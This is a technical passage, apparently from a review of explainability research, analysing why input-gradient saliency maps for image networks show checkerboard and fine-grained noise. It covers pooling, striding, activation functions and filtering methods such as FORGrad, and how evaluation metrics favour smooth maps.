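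P_max(f) = P_avg(f) + sin²(πf) · Σⱼ gⱼ²

where P_avg is the power under average pooling. Max pooling therefore produces the gradient of average pooling plus a random part that is zero at zero frequency and strongest at the Nyquist limit. In real feature maps, edges and textures influence which pixel wins, so the random part is only an approximation. It does fit an observation in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, where some of the high-frequency patterns in gradients are less regular than a checkerboard and max pooling is the suspected cause.

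Some attribution methods change only this backward rule, so the network's predictions stay the same. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes a rule that divides the gradient in proportion to the activations in the window, which makes the maps smoother. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses a softmax, which gives pixel i a share proportional to exp(zᵢ/τ), where zᵢ is its activation and τ controls how evenly the gradient spreads. For activations of 3 and 1, the proportional rule gives shares of 75% and 25%, and the softmax with τ = 1 gives 88% and 12%. Neither rule gives the exact derivative of the network's output.

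### Measurements from layer to layer

Muzellec and colleagues, who developed the low-pass filter FORGrad for gradients, also looked for the layers where the high frequencies enter. They followed the gradient back from the prediction and calculated the slope of its Fourier signature at every layer. A slope closer to zero means more power at high frequencies.

In ResNet50V2, the slope jumped at each downsampling step and stayed roughly level between steps. In VGG16, it also jumped at each max-pooling layer, but the convolutions then smoothed the gradient until the next pooling layer. The size of the jumps is hard to interpret because the gradient gets larger and its Fourier signature longer at each step. Muzellec and colleagues warn against comparing slopes between blocks of different resolution. Comparing different networks at the same layer avoids this problem.

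A ResNet50 with random weights had nearly the same profile as the trained one, and an untrained VGG16 had slightly higher slopes than the trained one. This is expected from the overlap calculation, because the number of times a layer uses each pixel does not depend on the weights.

Replacing max pooling with average pooling made a much larger difference. In ResNet50, the slopes became clearly steeper, which means less fine detail. In VGG16, the gradient had more high-frequency power after a max-pooling layer, and less after an average-pooling layer, than after a convolution.

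VGG16 gives better evidence about max pooling than ResNet50V2 does, because it has no strided convolutions. In the Keras version of ResNet50V2, the "max-pooling" layers between blocks have a window of one pixel and a stride of 2. With only one pixel to choose from, these layers just discard three pixels out of four. Each one sits beside a 3 × 3 convolution that also has a stride of 2. The only max-pooling layer with a larger window is near the input. If Muzellec and colleagues used this version, as the network's name suggests, most of the jumps that they attribute to max pooling in ResNet50V2 come from striding.

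Even with average pooling, some fine detail remained in ResNet50, and its Fourier signatures turned upwards at the highest frequencies. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that striding is the cause, although elsewhere they describe replacing the strided convolutions too. ReLUs may also contribute, because they can set the gradient to zero at one position and let it through at the next.

Muzellec and colleagues varied the stride of the max-pooling layers in a trained VGG16. A stride of 1 added less high-frequency power to the gradient than a stride of 2. A stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2, possibly because the spectrum of a single non-zero pixel is already flat, so wider spacing need not make it flatter. With a stride of 1, the windows overlap and more pixels get some gradient, but a pixel with a larger value than its neighbours is still the maximum in several windows, so the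 gradient remains somewhat uneven.

### Aliasing in the forward pass

Striding also causes aliasing in the forward pass. A wave too fine for the new grid reappears as a coarser one. If a layer keeps only every second pixel, a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel turns into uniform brightness. In a 224-pixel row, a stride of 2 leaves 112 samples, so a wave with 100 cycles becomes indistinguishable from one with 12.

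The gradient pattern is the same effect in reverse. If two waves produce identical samples, the score responds equally to both, so the gradient contains both. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) explains that in image generators, a transposed convolution first inserts zeros between the values, which copies the low-frequency spectrum into the high frequencies. Its kernel then has to remove the copies, but a learned kernel may not remove them. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) adds that 3 × 3 kernels are too small to correct such a wide frequency band in medium- to high-resolution images.

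So a gradient of 2, 1, 2, 1 is a correct derivative. If all three weights are 1, adding +1, −1, +1, −1 to the pixels raises every output by 1.

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before downsampling it, which weakens or removes waves too fine for the new grid. Most convolutional networks skip this step. *Geodesics of learned representations* (2015) showed the resulting aliasing in VGG by constructing sequences of images that take the most direct path between two pictures in the network's representation. The sequences had conspicuous aliasing artefacts, which the article attributes to 2 × 2 max pooling. It replaces max pooling with L2 pooling, which combines squared activations.

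*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) showed how to add blurring without giving up max pooling. Max pooling with a stride of 2 is the same as taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. Zhang inserts a blur between these two steps and calls the combination of blurring and downsampling BlurPool.

Zhang's example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Ordinary max pooling turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1, or into 1, 1, 1, 1 if the row is first shifted by one pixel. With blurring, the two results are much closer together: 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. For strided convolutions, Zhang runs the convolution and the ReLU at full resolution and then applies BlurPool.

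On ImageNet, blurring raised the accuracy of ResNet50 by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. The network also gave two shifted copies of an image the same label more often, by 0.8 points with the weakest filter and 2.1 with the strongest. This consistency improved more on CIFAR-10, where a five-pixel filter raised it from 88.1% to 96.3% for a VGG network trained without shifted images.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that blurring had a relatively small benefit on ImageNet in its own tests. For images unlike those in training, a one-pixel shift still changed the blurred networks' prediction up to 20% of the time. Later designs, which *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) surveys, learn the blurring filter, use wavelets, or discard high frequencies directly in the Fourier transform.

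### The effect of blurring on gradients

Zhang measured predictions, generated images and feature maps, not gradients, but the effect of a blur on the gradient follows from the same arithmetic. The backward pass first inserts zeros between the gradient's values and then applies the blur. A uniform gradient becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and the filter ¼, ½, ¼ turns this into 0.5 everywhere. If a layer downsamples by cutting off the high frequencies in the Fourier transform, the gradient it passes back has no power above the cut-off.

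BlurPool does not remove every source of fine detail. With max pooling, the smooth gradient still passes through the step that takes the maximum at every position, which again sends each value to a single pixel. With strided convolutions, it passes through a ReLU. Zhang also left the first strided convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet, which is the layer closest to the pixels, unblurred because running it at full resolution would take too much computation.

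Kinoshita and Kiya tested a similar remedy. Before each strided convolution, they inserted a fixed layer that averages over a block as wide as the stride. Sending a uniform gradient back through one layer of a small network produced a checkerboard, which the fixed layer removed completely. With the fixed layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.5% to 67.1% for the small network and from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18. They credit the improvement to removing checkerboards from the training gradients, but the fixed layer also reduces aliasing in the forward pass, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

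The most direct evidence on attribution maps comes from Herdt and colleagues, who compared several ways to smooth gradients in the hidden layers of trained networks. One method changes only the backward pass. At each strided convolution after the first, it averages the gradient with three copies of itself, shifted by one pixel horizontally, vertically and diagonally. This turns a gradient that alternates 2, 1, 2, 1 into 1.5 everywhere. Another method replaces the strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a bilinear downsampling step between them, trained to reproduce the original layer's output. For ResNet50, this lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.15% to 76.05%.

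The backward averaging reduced the gradient's total variation by 19.5% and the replacement layers by 12.6%, averaged over four networks and their hidden layers. Applying the same averaging in the forward pass of a trained ResNet34 lowered its accuracy from 73.3% to 53.3%, so a network apparently has to train with forward averaging to benefit from it.

The smoother maps were not clearly more accurate. To test them, Herdt and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring parts of an image first and recorded how quickly the class score fell. With DeepLift, an attribution method that compares activations with those for a baseline image, the deletion results on ImageNet networks were 11.8% worse with the replacement layers and 16.2% worse with backward averaging. In the reverse test, which inserts the highest-scoring parts into a blurred image, the results improved by 2.1% and 0.8%. Herdt and colleagues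 think the stride may really make the original networks depend more on some pixels than on others.

These results may not carry over to pixel-level maps. In the ResNet34 examples, the checkerboard was strong in hidden layers, but the maps at the input looked smooth with every method. The wide first convolution, with its ratio of 16 to 9, may be one reason.

### Vision transformers

Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering the gradient helped vision transformers less than it helped convolutional networks. They suggest this is because transformers lack max pooling and striding and have smoother gradients. But transformers do have one strided layer, which cuts the image into patches and converts each patch to a list of numbers. Ortega Caro and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals its kernel width.

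With 16-pixel patches, this layer uses every pixel exactly once, so the patches do not overlap. A uniform incoming gradient would still produce the same pattern in every patch. In a 224-pixel image, this pattern repeats 14 times in each direction, so its frequencies are multiples of 14 cycles per image. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights, adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 shifted towards lower frequencies. This suggests that sharing weights across patches contributes to the fine detail, although using separate weights also changes what the network learns.

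In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) report grid-like patterns in the gradients of vision transformers, which they attribute to the patch layer and to attention, the mechanism that passes information between patches. They suppress these patterns by averaging 50 maps. For each map, they rotate the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, compute the map from part of the gradient and rotate it back. The object then lines up across the maps but the grid does not, so averaging blurs the grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes a fine texture in gradient maps from Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. The paper reports that the texture lines up with the windows, but this is a visual observation and not a measurement.

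## Why input gradients give fine detail extra weight

Even a model with no downsampling layers can have an input gradient full of fine detail. Take a linear model whose input contains a coarse wave of amplitude a and a fine wave of amplitude b:

y = 0.1a + 10b

In an image with a = 10 and b = 0.1, the coarse and fine waves each add 1 to the output. But the derivatives are 0.1 for the coarse wave and 10 for the fine one, so in the gradient the fine wave is 100 times as strong as the coarse one and has 10,000 times its power.

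Training can produce such weights. In the one-layer model from the section on training, two waves that correlate equally with the label end up with weights inversely proportional to their amplitudes.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change per unit of change in an input. Contribution is how much the input's actual value adds to the output, compared with a baseline such as zero. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two have different units, because sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input and contribution in output alone. It gives the example of sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) with both inputs at zero. The derivatives with respect to X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0, but the sine term contributes 0 to the output and the cosine term contributes 1.

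Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to illustrate the difference between derivatives and contributions. After ten years, a dollar in the first becomes $1.05 and a dollar in the second becomes $10. The derivatives show that an extra dollar should go into the second. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues consider derivatives useful for deciding how to change an input, as in an adversarial attack, but think an explanation should usually be about contributions.

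Gradients can also understate an input's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input increases, then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input caused the entire rise.

Multiplying a gradient by the input gives an estimate of the change in output, as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) explains. For the two waves, the products are 0.1 × 10 and 10 × 0.1, so both equal 1. The attribution method Gradient × input, however, multiplies pixel by pixel instead of wave by wave. If C and D are the coarse and fine wave patterns, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1, the resulting map is

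(0.1C + 10D) · (10C + 0.1D) = C² + D² + 100.01 · CD

The two waves are uncorrelated, so the last term sums to zero over the image and the map has the correct total of 2. But at most pixels the last term is by far the largest, and it alternates as quickly as the fine wave, so the map is still grainy.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, also measures sensitivity rather than contribution. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tested it on a regression problem with known effects. For inputs with a linear effect, both SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave a score of about 1 regardless of the input's value, although the true contribution rises and falls with that value.

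### Differentiation as a high-pass filter

A linear model's output never oscillates as a pixel brightens. When a network's output does oscillate, differentiation adds another bias. Suppose one pixel's brightness x goes from 0 to 1 and the output follows

f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.05 · sin(2π · 40x)

Suppose a function is the sum of a slow wave with amplitude 1 and frequency 1 and a fast ripple with amplitude 0.05 and frequency 40. Differentiating a wave of frequency ω multiplies its amplitude by 2πω, so the slow wave's slope reaches 2π and the ripple's reaches 0.05 × 2π × 40, or 4π. The ripple barely affects the function's output, but its contribution to the gradient has twice the amplitude of the slow wave's.

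This is the high-pass theorem in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. A companion theorem proves that, in methods that average over random changes to the input, the averaging is a low-pass filter. The proof uses the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, which states that the Fourier transform of any integrable function tends to zero at high frequencies. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, averaging multiplies a wave of frequency ω by e^(−2π²σ²ω²).

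SmoothGrad combines differentiation with Gaussian smoothing, so its response to a wave of frequency ω is 2πω · e^(−2π²σ²ω²). The factor ω suppresses slow waves and the exponential suppresses fast ones, so SmoothGrad is a band-pass filter that peaks at ω = 1/(2πσ). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes SmoothGrad's output as an estimate of the gradient of a noise-smoothed model.

SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, although Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) dispute this in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*. They expand SmoothGrad into a series that begins with the ordinary gradient and continues with higher-order derivatives multiplied by powers of σ, and they find no term for smoothing. The smoothing comes from all the terms together. For a wave of frequency ω, the series multiplies the gradient by 1 − 2π²σ²ω² + …, which adds up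 to e^(−2π²σ²ω²).

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, which can cancel the amplification exactly. For a function of one pixel, the average slope between the baseline and the real value, times the distance between them, equals the difference in output. The ripple above can change that difference by at most 0.1, whatever its frequency. In an image, all pixels change together along the path, so the guarantee applies to the sum of the scores in the map but not to each pixel's score.

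### The noise level and reversed rankings

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, so that positive and negative values cannot cancel. *On Spectral Properties* derives a filter for this method too. It treats the average as the energy of a gradient smoothed by √p, where p is the distribution of the noise. The square root of a Gaussian is another Gaussian, √2 times as wide, and the power of its Fourier transform is proportional to e^(−8π²σ²ω²). Differentiation multiplies power by 4π²ω². With S_f for the power spectrum of the network's output, the result is

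E[(∇f)²] ∝ ∫ ω² · e^(−8π²σ²ω²) · S_f(ω) dω

The filter is the part in front of S_f. At its peak, the derivative of its logarithm, 2/ω − 16π²σ²ω, is zero, which gives

ω = 1/(2√2πσ)

The peak is at about 11 cycles over the brightness range when the noise is 1% of that range, and at about 1.1 cycles when the noise is 10%.

Under this formula, changing σ can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose the output oscillates once over the brightness range of pixel A and four times over that of pixel B, with the same amplitude. Without noise, the filter gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 16. At σ = 0.1, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.00005. The ranking reverses at σ ≈ 0.05, so a user could make either pixel look more important by choosing the noise level.

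The derivation has a flaw, though, because the average of squared gradients is not in general the energy of a smoothed gradient. For f(x) = sin(2πωx), the exact average is

2π²ω² · [1 + cos(4πωx) · e^(−8π²σ²ω²)]

The exponential weakens only the cosine term. The 1 remains at any noise level because the square of a rapid oscillation still averages one half. So if both pixels are at the steepest points of their waves, B always ranks above A.

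The average of the squared gradients equals the square of their average plus their variance. SmoothGrad's band-pass filter applies to the average. VarGrad maps the variance, which Seo and colleagues show depends on higher-order derivatives and not on the gradient itself. Fast ripples in the gradient that cancel out in the average still add to the variance, so they remain in the average of the squares.

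The reversal does hold for plain SmoothGrad, where the two pixels swap order at σ ≈ 0.07. For SmoothGrad-Squared, the ResNet50 maps in *On Spectral Properties* change visibly with σ, but the filter may not be the reason, because strong noise also makes the image very different from the training images.

These frequencies describe how the network's output varies with pixel values, not how the image varies across space, so the high-pass theorem alone cannot explain visible grain in attribution maps. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way and rewire the network's input to keep its output the same, every function frequency is unchanged and both theorems still hold, but a smooth attribution map becomes scrambled. *On Spectral Properties* acknowledges the distinction and reports that spatially fine features also tend to have high function frequency, but its evidence for this is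 example images.

### ReLU kinks and shattered gradients

In a ReLU network, high function frequencies come from kinks in the output, where a unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps. For example, the output might rise by 0.01 as a pixel brightens by 0.01, then fall by the same amount over the next 0.01. This hardly affects the prediction, but the gradient switches from +1 to −1. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the same gradient instability between images that look identical to people and that the network classifies the same way.

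*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied these jumps because they make deep networks hard to train. The paper used untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the gradient was like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

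They explain this by counting paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. Suppose each of two inputs activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units in every layer are active for both. Over L layers, each input activates 1/2^L of the paths, and 1/4^L of the paths are active for both. So only 1/2^L of the paths active for one input are also active for the other, and this fraction is the correlation between the two gradients. After ten layers it is about 0.001.

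Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline. In residual networks with batch normalisation, the correlation falls only as about 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues also compared the gradients of 256 CIFAR-10 images in convolutional networks. The similarities between images soon disappeared as networks without skip connections got deeper, but were still visible at 50 layers in networks with skip connections.

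Balduzzi and colleagues' theory of shattering applies to networks before training, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. It also compares gradients at different inputs, not at neighbouring pixels of one map. Later work nevertheless used the theory to explain why explanations are unstable. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which studies weather forecasts, uses the same sum over paths to analyse convolutional networks. It finds that noise in the input's pixel values shifts the position of patterns in the attribution map.

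### From pixel values to positions in the image

Mehrpanah and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the power spectrum of a network's output along pixel values falls slowly at high frequencies, so does the spatial spectrum of its input gradient. The theorem assumes that neighbouring inputs have similar values, as neighbouring pixels in photographs usually do. When this holds, sharp changes in the output as pixel values vary appear as fine grain in the map.

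The proof replaces the network with a kernel method, which makes predictions by comparing an image x with the training images xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

The kernel k measures similarity, and αᵢ is the weight on training image i. This substitution comes from neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how very wide networks train. For ReLU networks, the kernel resembles the Laplace kernel, e^(−|x − x′|), which has a sharp peak at x = x′.

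The proof then compares one row of the image with the same row of a single training image, treating both as continuous curves of brightness. Suppose the image is darker than the training image to the left of some point and brighter to the right. The similarity has a pointed peak where the curves cross, so its derivative jumps from +1 to −1 there. This jump appears as a sharp edge in the gradient map. A kernel with a rounded peak, such as a Gaussian, would produce a gradual transition instead.

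Near the crossing, the difference in brightness is roughly s · (τ − τ₀), where τ is the position, τ₀ is the crossing and s is the rate of change. Moving along the row therefore has the same effect as changing a pixel value, and a function frequency of ω becomes a spatial frequency of sω. For example, if the difference grows by 0.05 per pixel and the function frequency is 4 cycles over the brightness range, the gradient has 0.2 cycles per pixel, or about 45 cycles across a 224-pixel image. If neighbouring pixels were unrelated, the difference would vary randomly from pixel to pixel, and the map would look noisy even with a smooth kernel.

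Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their theorem. It covers only the high-frequency end of the spectrum and relies on a theory of very wide networks and on continuous images. It also assumes that brightness varies smoothly, which excludes the sharp edges found in real photographs. Finally, the proof assumes that what the network learns is as smooth across the image as the training data, which seems plausible but has not been proven.

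The proof also leaves a gap between functions and images, because it applies the kernel to the brightness at each position separately, while a Laplace kernel for whole images depends on the total distance between them. The gradient of that whole-image kernel is proportional to the difference between the two images. With a single training image, the gradient map therefore has the spectrum of that difference, however sharp the kernel's peak is. The theorem describes a plausible mechanism, but the evidence that it affects real networks is mainly experimental.

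### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the prediction by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

The parameter β controls how sharply the function bends. The slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a range of about 4.4/β, and the function approaches ReLU as β grows. The networks were plain convolutional networks without skip connections or batch normalisation. In each setting, they differed only in β and in their random starting weights, with ten starts for each value of β.

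| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Network depth | Validation accuracy at which training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) | 28 × 28 | 3 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 4 | 70% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 112 × 112 | 5 | 60% |
| Imagenette | 224 × 224 | 5 | 60% |

To compare the maps, they computed each one's expected frequency, the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by power:

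EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

S is the map's power spectrum, averaged over all directions and scaled to a total of 1. If three quarters of a map's power is at 10 cycles per image and the rest at 50, its expected frequency is 20. Before taking the Fourier transform, they replaced the gradient values with their ranks, so the measure depends on the pattern of the map and not on the size of the gradients. (They also use it to estimate the explanation gap, which a later section discusses.)

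On average, expected frequency rose with β in all four settings, though individual runs varied, probably because of their starting weights. In the convolutional network for Imagenette, using softplus with β = 0.9 instead of ReLU roughly halved the expected frequency of plain gradient maps. These smoother maps were the exact gradients of the smoother networks, with no filtering or averaging.

Replacing ReLU with softplus can smooth a gradient map, because the backward pass multiplies the gradient at each position by the activation function's slope there. If a unit's inputs at four neighbouring positions are −3, −1, 1 and 3, the ReLU slopes are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With softplus at β = 0.9, the slopes are about 0.06, 0.29, 0.71 and 0.94, so they rise gradually across the image instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

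The experiment gives good evidence that the activation function affects how fine-grained the input gradients are. The evidence is weaker that it does so by changing the frequency content of the network's function, as the theorem describes, because the Fourier transform of a whole network is infeasible to compute. Some of the spectra also rise again at the highest frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues suspect this is because the networks rely on object edges, but checkerboard patterns from downsampling layers could produce a similar rise.

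Stopping at a fixed accuracy also matters because ReLU networks learn faster, so training every network for the same time would compare networks of unequal quality. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the accuracy limit and trained for about 200 epochs, a higher β still generally meant more fine detail, but the trend was less clear. The smoothest networks also reached lower validation accuracy, so making the gradient smoother may reduce accuracy. The accuracies at which training stopped are low for such small sets of classes, and better-trained networks might respond differently.

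Batch normalisation considerably increased the high-frequency end of the spectrum, which fits the earlier finding that it helps networks learn from fine detail. Depth made little difference, although *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites measurements in which gradient noise grows with depth. Skip connections slightly increased the fine detail, but Balduzzi and colleagues found that they made gradients less noisy. Mehrpanah and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. The two findings may be compatible, since the first concerns the gradient's pattern across an image after training and the second concerns how similar gradients are between inputs before training.

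*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU as the norm in modern architectures. The theory predicts a lower expected frequency with GELU than with ReLU, but Mehrpanah and colleagues found the opposite in a vision transformer. When they trained ViT-B16 on Imagenette, expected frequency was slightly higher with GELU, at 0.248 against 0.239 on their paper's scale. They suggest that transformers correspond to a different kernel. Both values were far below the 0.390 of the convolutional ReLU network, so in this comparison the architecture mattered more than the activation function.

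## Filtering and averaging attribution maps

Someone who has to explain an existing network usually can't retrain it with a smoother activation function or different downsampling layers, but they can filter the gradients, average them, or compute them at another layer. All of these make a map look cleaner. Blurring a map of random numbers also makes it look cleaner, so researchers use numerical measures to compare the results.

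### Insertion, deletion, μFidelity and stability

The most common measures alter the image and record how the class probability changes. Deletion starts from the whole image and replaces pixels with a baseline value, often black, beginning with those the map scores highest. The deletion score is the average probability as pixels are replaced. A lower score is better, because the probability falls quickly if the map is good. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores pixels in the same order, so a higher average is better. The faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

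Suppose an image has four regions, A to D, which add 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to the class probability. If a map ranks them in that order, deletion produces the probabilities 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.28. Insertion produces 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.62. The faithfulness score is the insertion average minus the deletion average, or 0.34. A map with the opposite ranking scores −0.34.

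Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that only the ranking of the scores affects the result. Scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for the four regions give the same result as 100, 3, 1 and 0, although the second map would look like a single bright region.

μFidelity does use the values. It hides random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the class score with the sum of the map's scores for the hidden pixels. If we hide every possible pair of regions in the example, the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0 have a correlation of 1 with the falls. For 100, 3, 1 and 0, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.84.

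Stability is the distance between a method's maps for an image and for a slightly noisy copy of the image, so lower is better. This measure means little without the others, because a method that returned the same map for every image would score a perfect 0.

### FORGrad

FORGrad, short for "Fourier Reparation of the Gradients", is the low-pass filter that Muzellec and colleagues developed. It works with any method that uses the input gradient:

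1. Compute the input gradient by backpropagation.
2. Take its Fourier transform.
3. Set every coefficient above the cut-off frequency σ to zero.
4. Transform the result back into an array of pixels.
5. Compute the attribution from this filtered gradient in the usual way. Gradient × input, for example, multiplies it by the pixel values.

To choose the cut-off, they tested values from 224 (no filtering) down almost to zero on 1,280 images from the ImageNet validation set. For each combination of network and attribution method, they kept the value with the highest average faithfulness score. The best value varied across networks and methods. In their example for Gradient × input, the best value was 10. At 80 the map already had larger patches than the unfiltered one, and at 5 it was too diffuse to read.

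They give σ in cycles per image, but a 224-pixel row can hold at most 112 cycles, so σ may be the width of the retained part of the spectrum rather than its radius. If so, a σ of 10 keeps frequencies up to about 5 cycles per image, not much higher than the limit of 3.5 cycles per image for Grad-CAM on ResNet50.

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) criticises FORGrad because it uses the same cut-off for every image and can only suppress high frequencies.

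The table shows the results for ResNet50 on another 1,280 validation images. Where there are two numbers, the second is with FORGrad. Sobol is a black-box method that, like RISE, masks several regions at once.

| Method | Faithfulness | μFidelity | Stability (lower is better) | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.53 | 0.78 → 0.89 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.35 | 0.73 → 0.77 |
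| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 8.25 → 7.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 42.7 → 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 46.6 → 48.3 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.003 → 0.004 | 41.5 → 40.6 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.003 → 0.005 | 42.1 → 40.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 5.24 |
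| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 368 |
| Sobol | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 578 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 626 |

Filtering takes almost no extra time. SmoothGrad with FORGrad came within 0.04 of RISE's faithfulness score and was about 13 times as fast. Saliency with FORGrad scored lower but was about 700 times as fast as RISE.

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared gained nothing. Both already scored 0.36 without a filter, so on this network FORGrad mostly raised weaker methods to a level that two older methods had reached by other means. (VarGrad's fall of 0.01 is negligible next to a standard deviation of 0.05 between images.)

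Filtering the finished map helped SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients less than filtering the gradient did. SmoothGrad rose to 0.32 instead of 0.37, and Integrated Gradients to 0.26 instead of 0.31. For Saliency, the order made no difference. In the two-wave model of the previous section, filtering the gradient first erases the fine wave's contribution from a Gradient × input map, while filtering the finished map preserves the total.

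Most of the gains were smaller on a vision transformer. Saliency rose from 0.09 to 0.10 and Gradient × input stayed at 0.16, but Guided Backpropagation rose from 0.05 to 0.10 and SmoothGrad from 0.11 to 0.17. The most likely reason is that transformers have smoother gradients, so a low-pass filter has less to remove.

On ConvNeXt, the score for Saliency rose from −0.01 to 0.06, but the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. The search can choose "no filter", so tuning cannot lower the score on the tuning images. Either the chosen cut-off lowered the score on new images or one of the numbers is wrong.

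### What the measures reward

Muzellec and colleagues chose FORGrad's cut-off to maximise faithfulness, and their main result is an improvement in faithfulness, so the result could be circular. They reply that they tuned and tested on different images, and that stability also improved for most methods even though they did not tune for it. They also randomised a network's weights layer by layer to check whether each method's maps changed in response. The same methods passed this check with FORGrad as without it.

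Using separate test images rules out overfitting, which was unlikely anyway with a single number fitted to 1,280 images. But the faithfulness score itself may favour smooth maps, and separate images don't address that. The other metrics offer only mixed support. Muzellec and colleagues state in conference slides that FORGrad improves all of them, but μFidelity hardly changed, and stability got slightly worse for three of the seven methods.

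They blame the flat μFidelity scores on a bias towards fine detail, and tested this with maps that contain no information about the network. The smooth random maps each had one soft blob at a random position. For the fine-grained ones, they scattered the blob's pixels over the whole image. These are the average scores for 1,000 maps of each kind:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Faithfulness | μFidelity |
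|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.39 |
| Random, smooth | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.14 |
| Random, fine-grained | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.31 |

The fine-grained random maps scored 0.31 on μFidelity, about four fifths of Saliency's score, while the smooth ones scored 0.14. μFidelity scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a filtered map is better than a grainy one.

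The deletion half of the faithfulness score favors scattered pixels, although Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the score has no apparent bias. In their experiment, scattered random pixels did almost as well as Saliency on deletion. Blackening pixels all over an image probably disrupts every part of it, while a black blob in a random place often misses the object. The experiment also leaves out the case that matters most for FORGrad, where maps locate the object roughly correctly and differ only in smoothness.

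A control experiment that replaced deleted pixels with random noise instead of a constant value gives some evidence about that case. Filtering raised Saliency's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but made its deletion score slightly worse, at 0.09 instead of 0.08. Of the seven white-box methods, six improved on insertion. On deletion, five got worse and only Integrated Gradients improved, by 0.01. A statistical analysis across methods and networks found a similar imbalance, with a Bayes factor of 11.33 for the change in insertion and 1.79 for the change in deletion. Muzellec and colleagues treat 5 as the threshold for substantial evidence.

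So faithfulness improves mostly on the insertion metric. This may be because a network can recognise part of an object more easily from one solid patch than from the same number of scattered pixels. If so, smooth maps score higher on insertion partly because the inserted pixels form a more natural picture.

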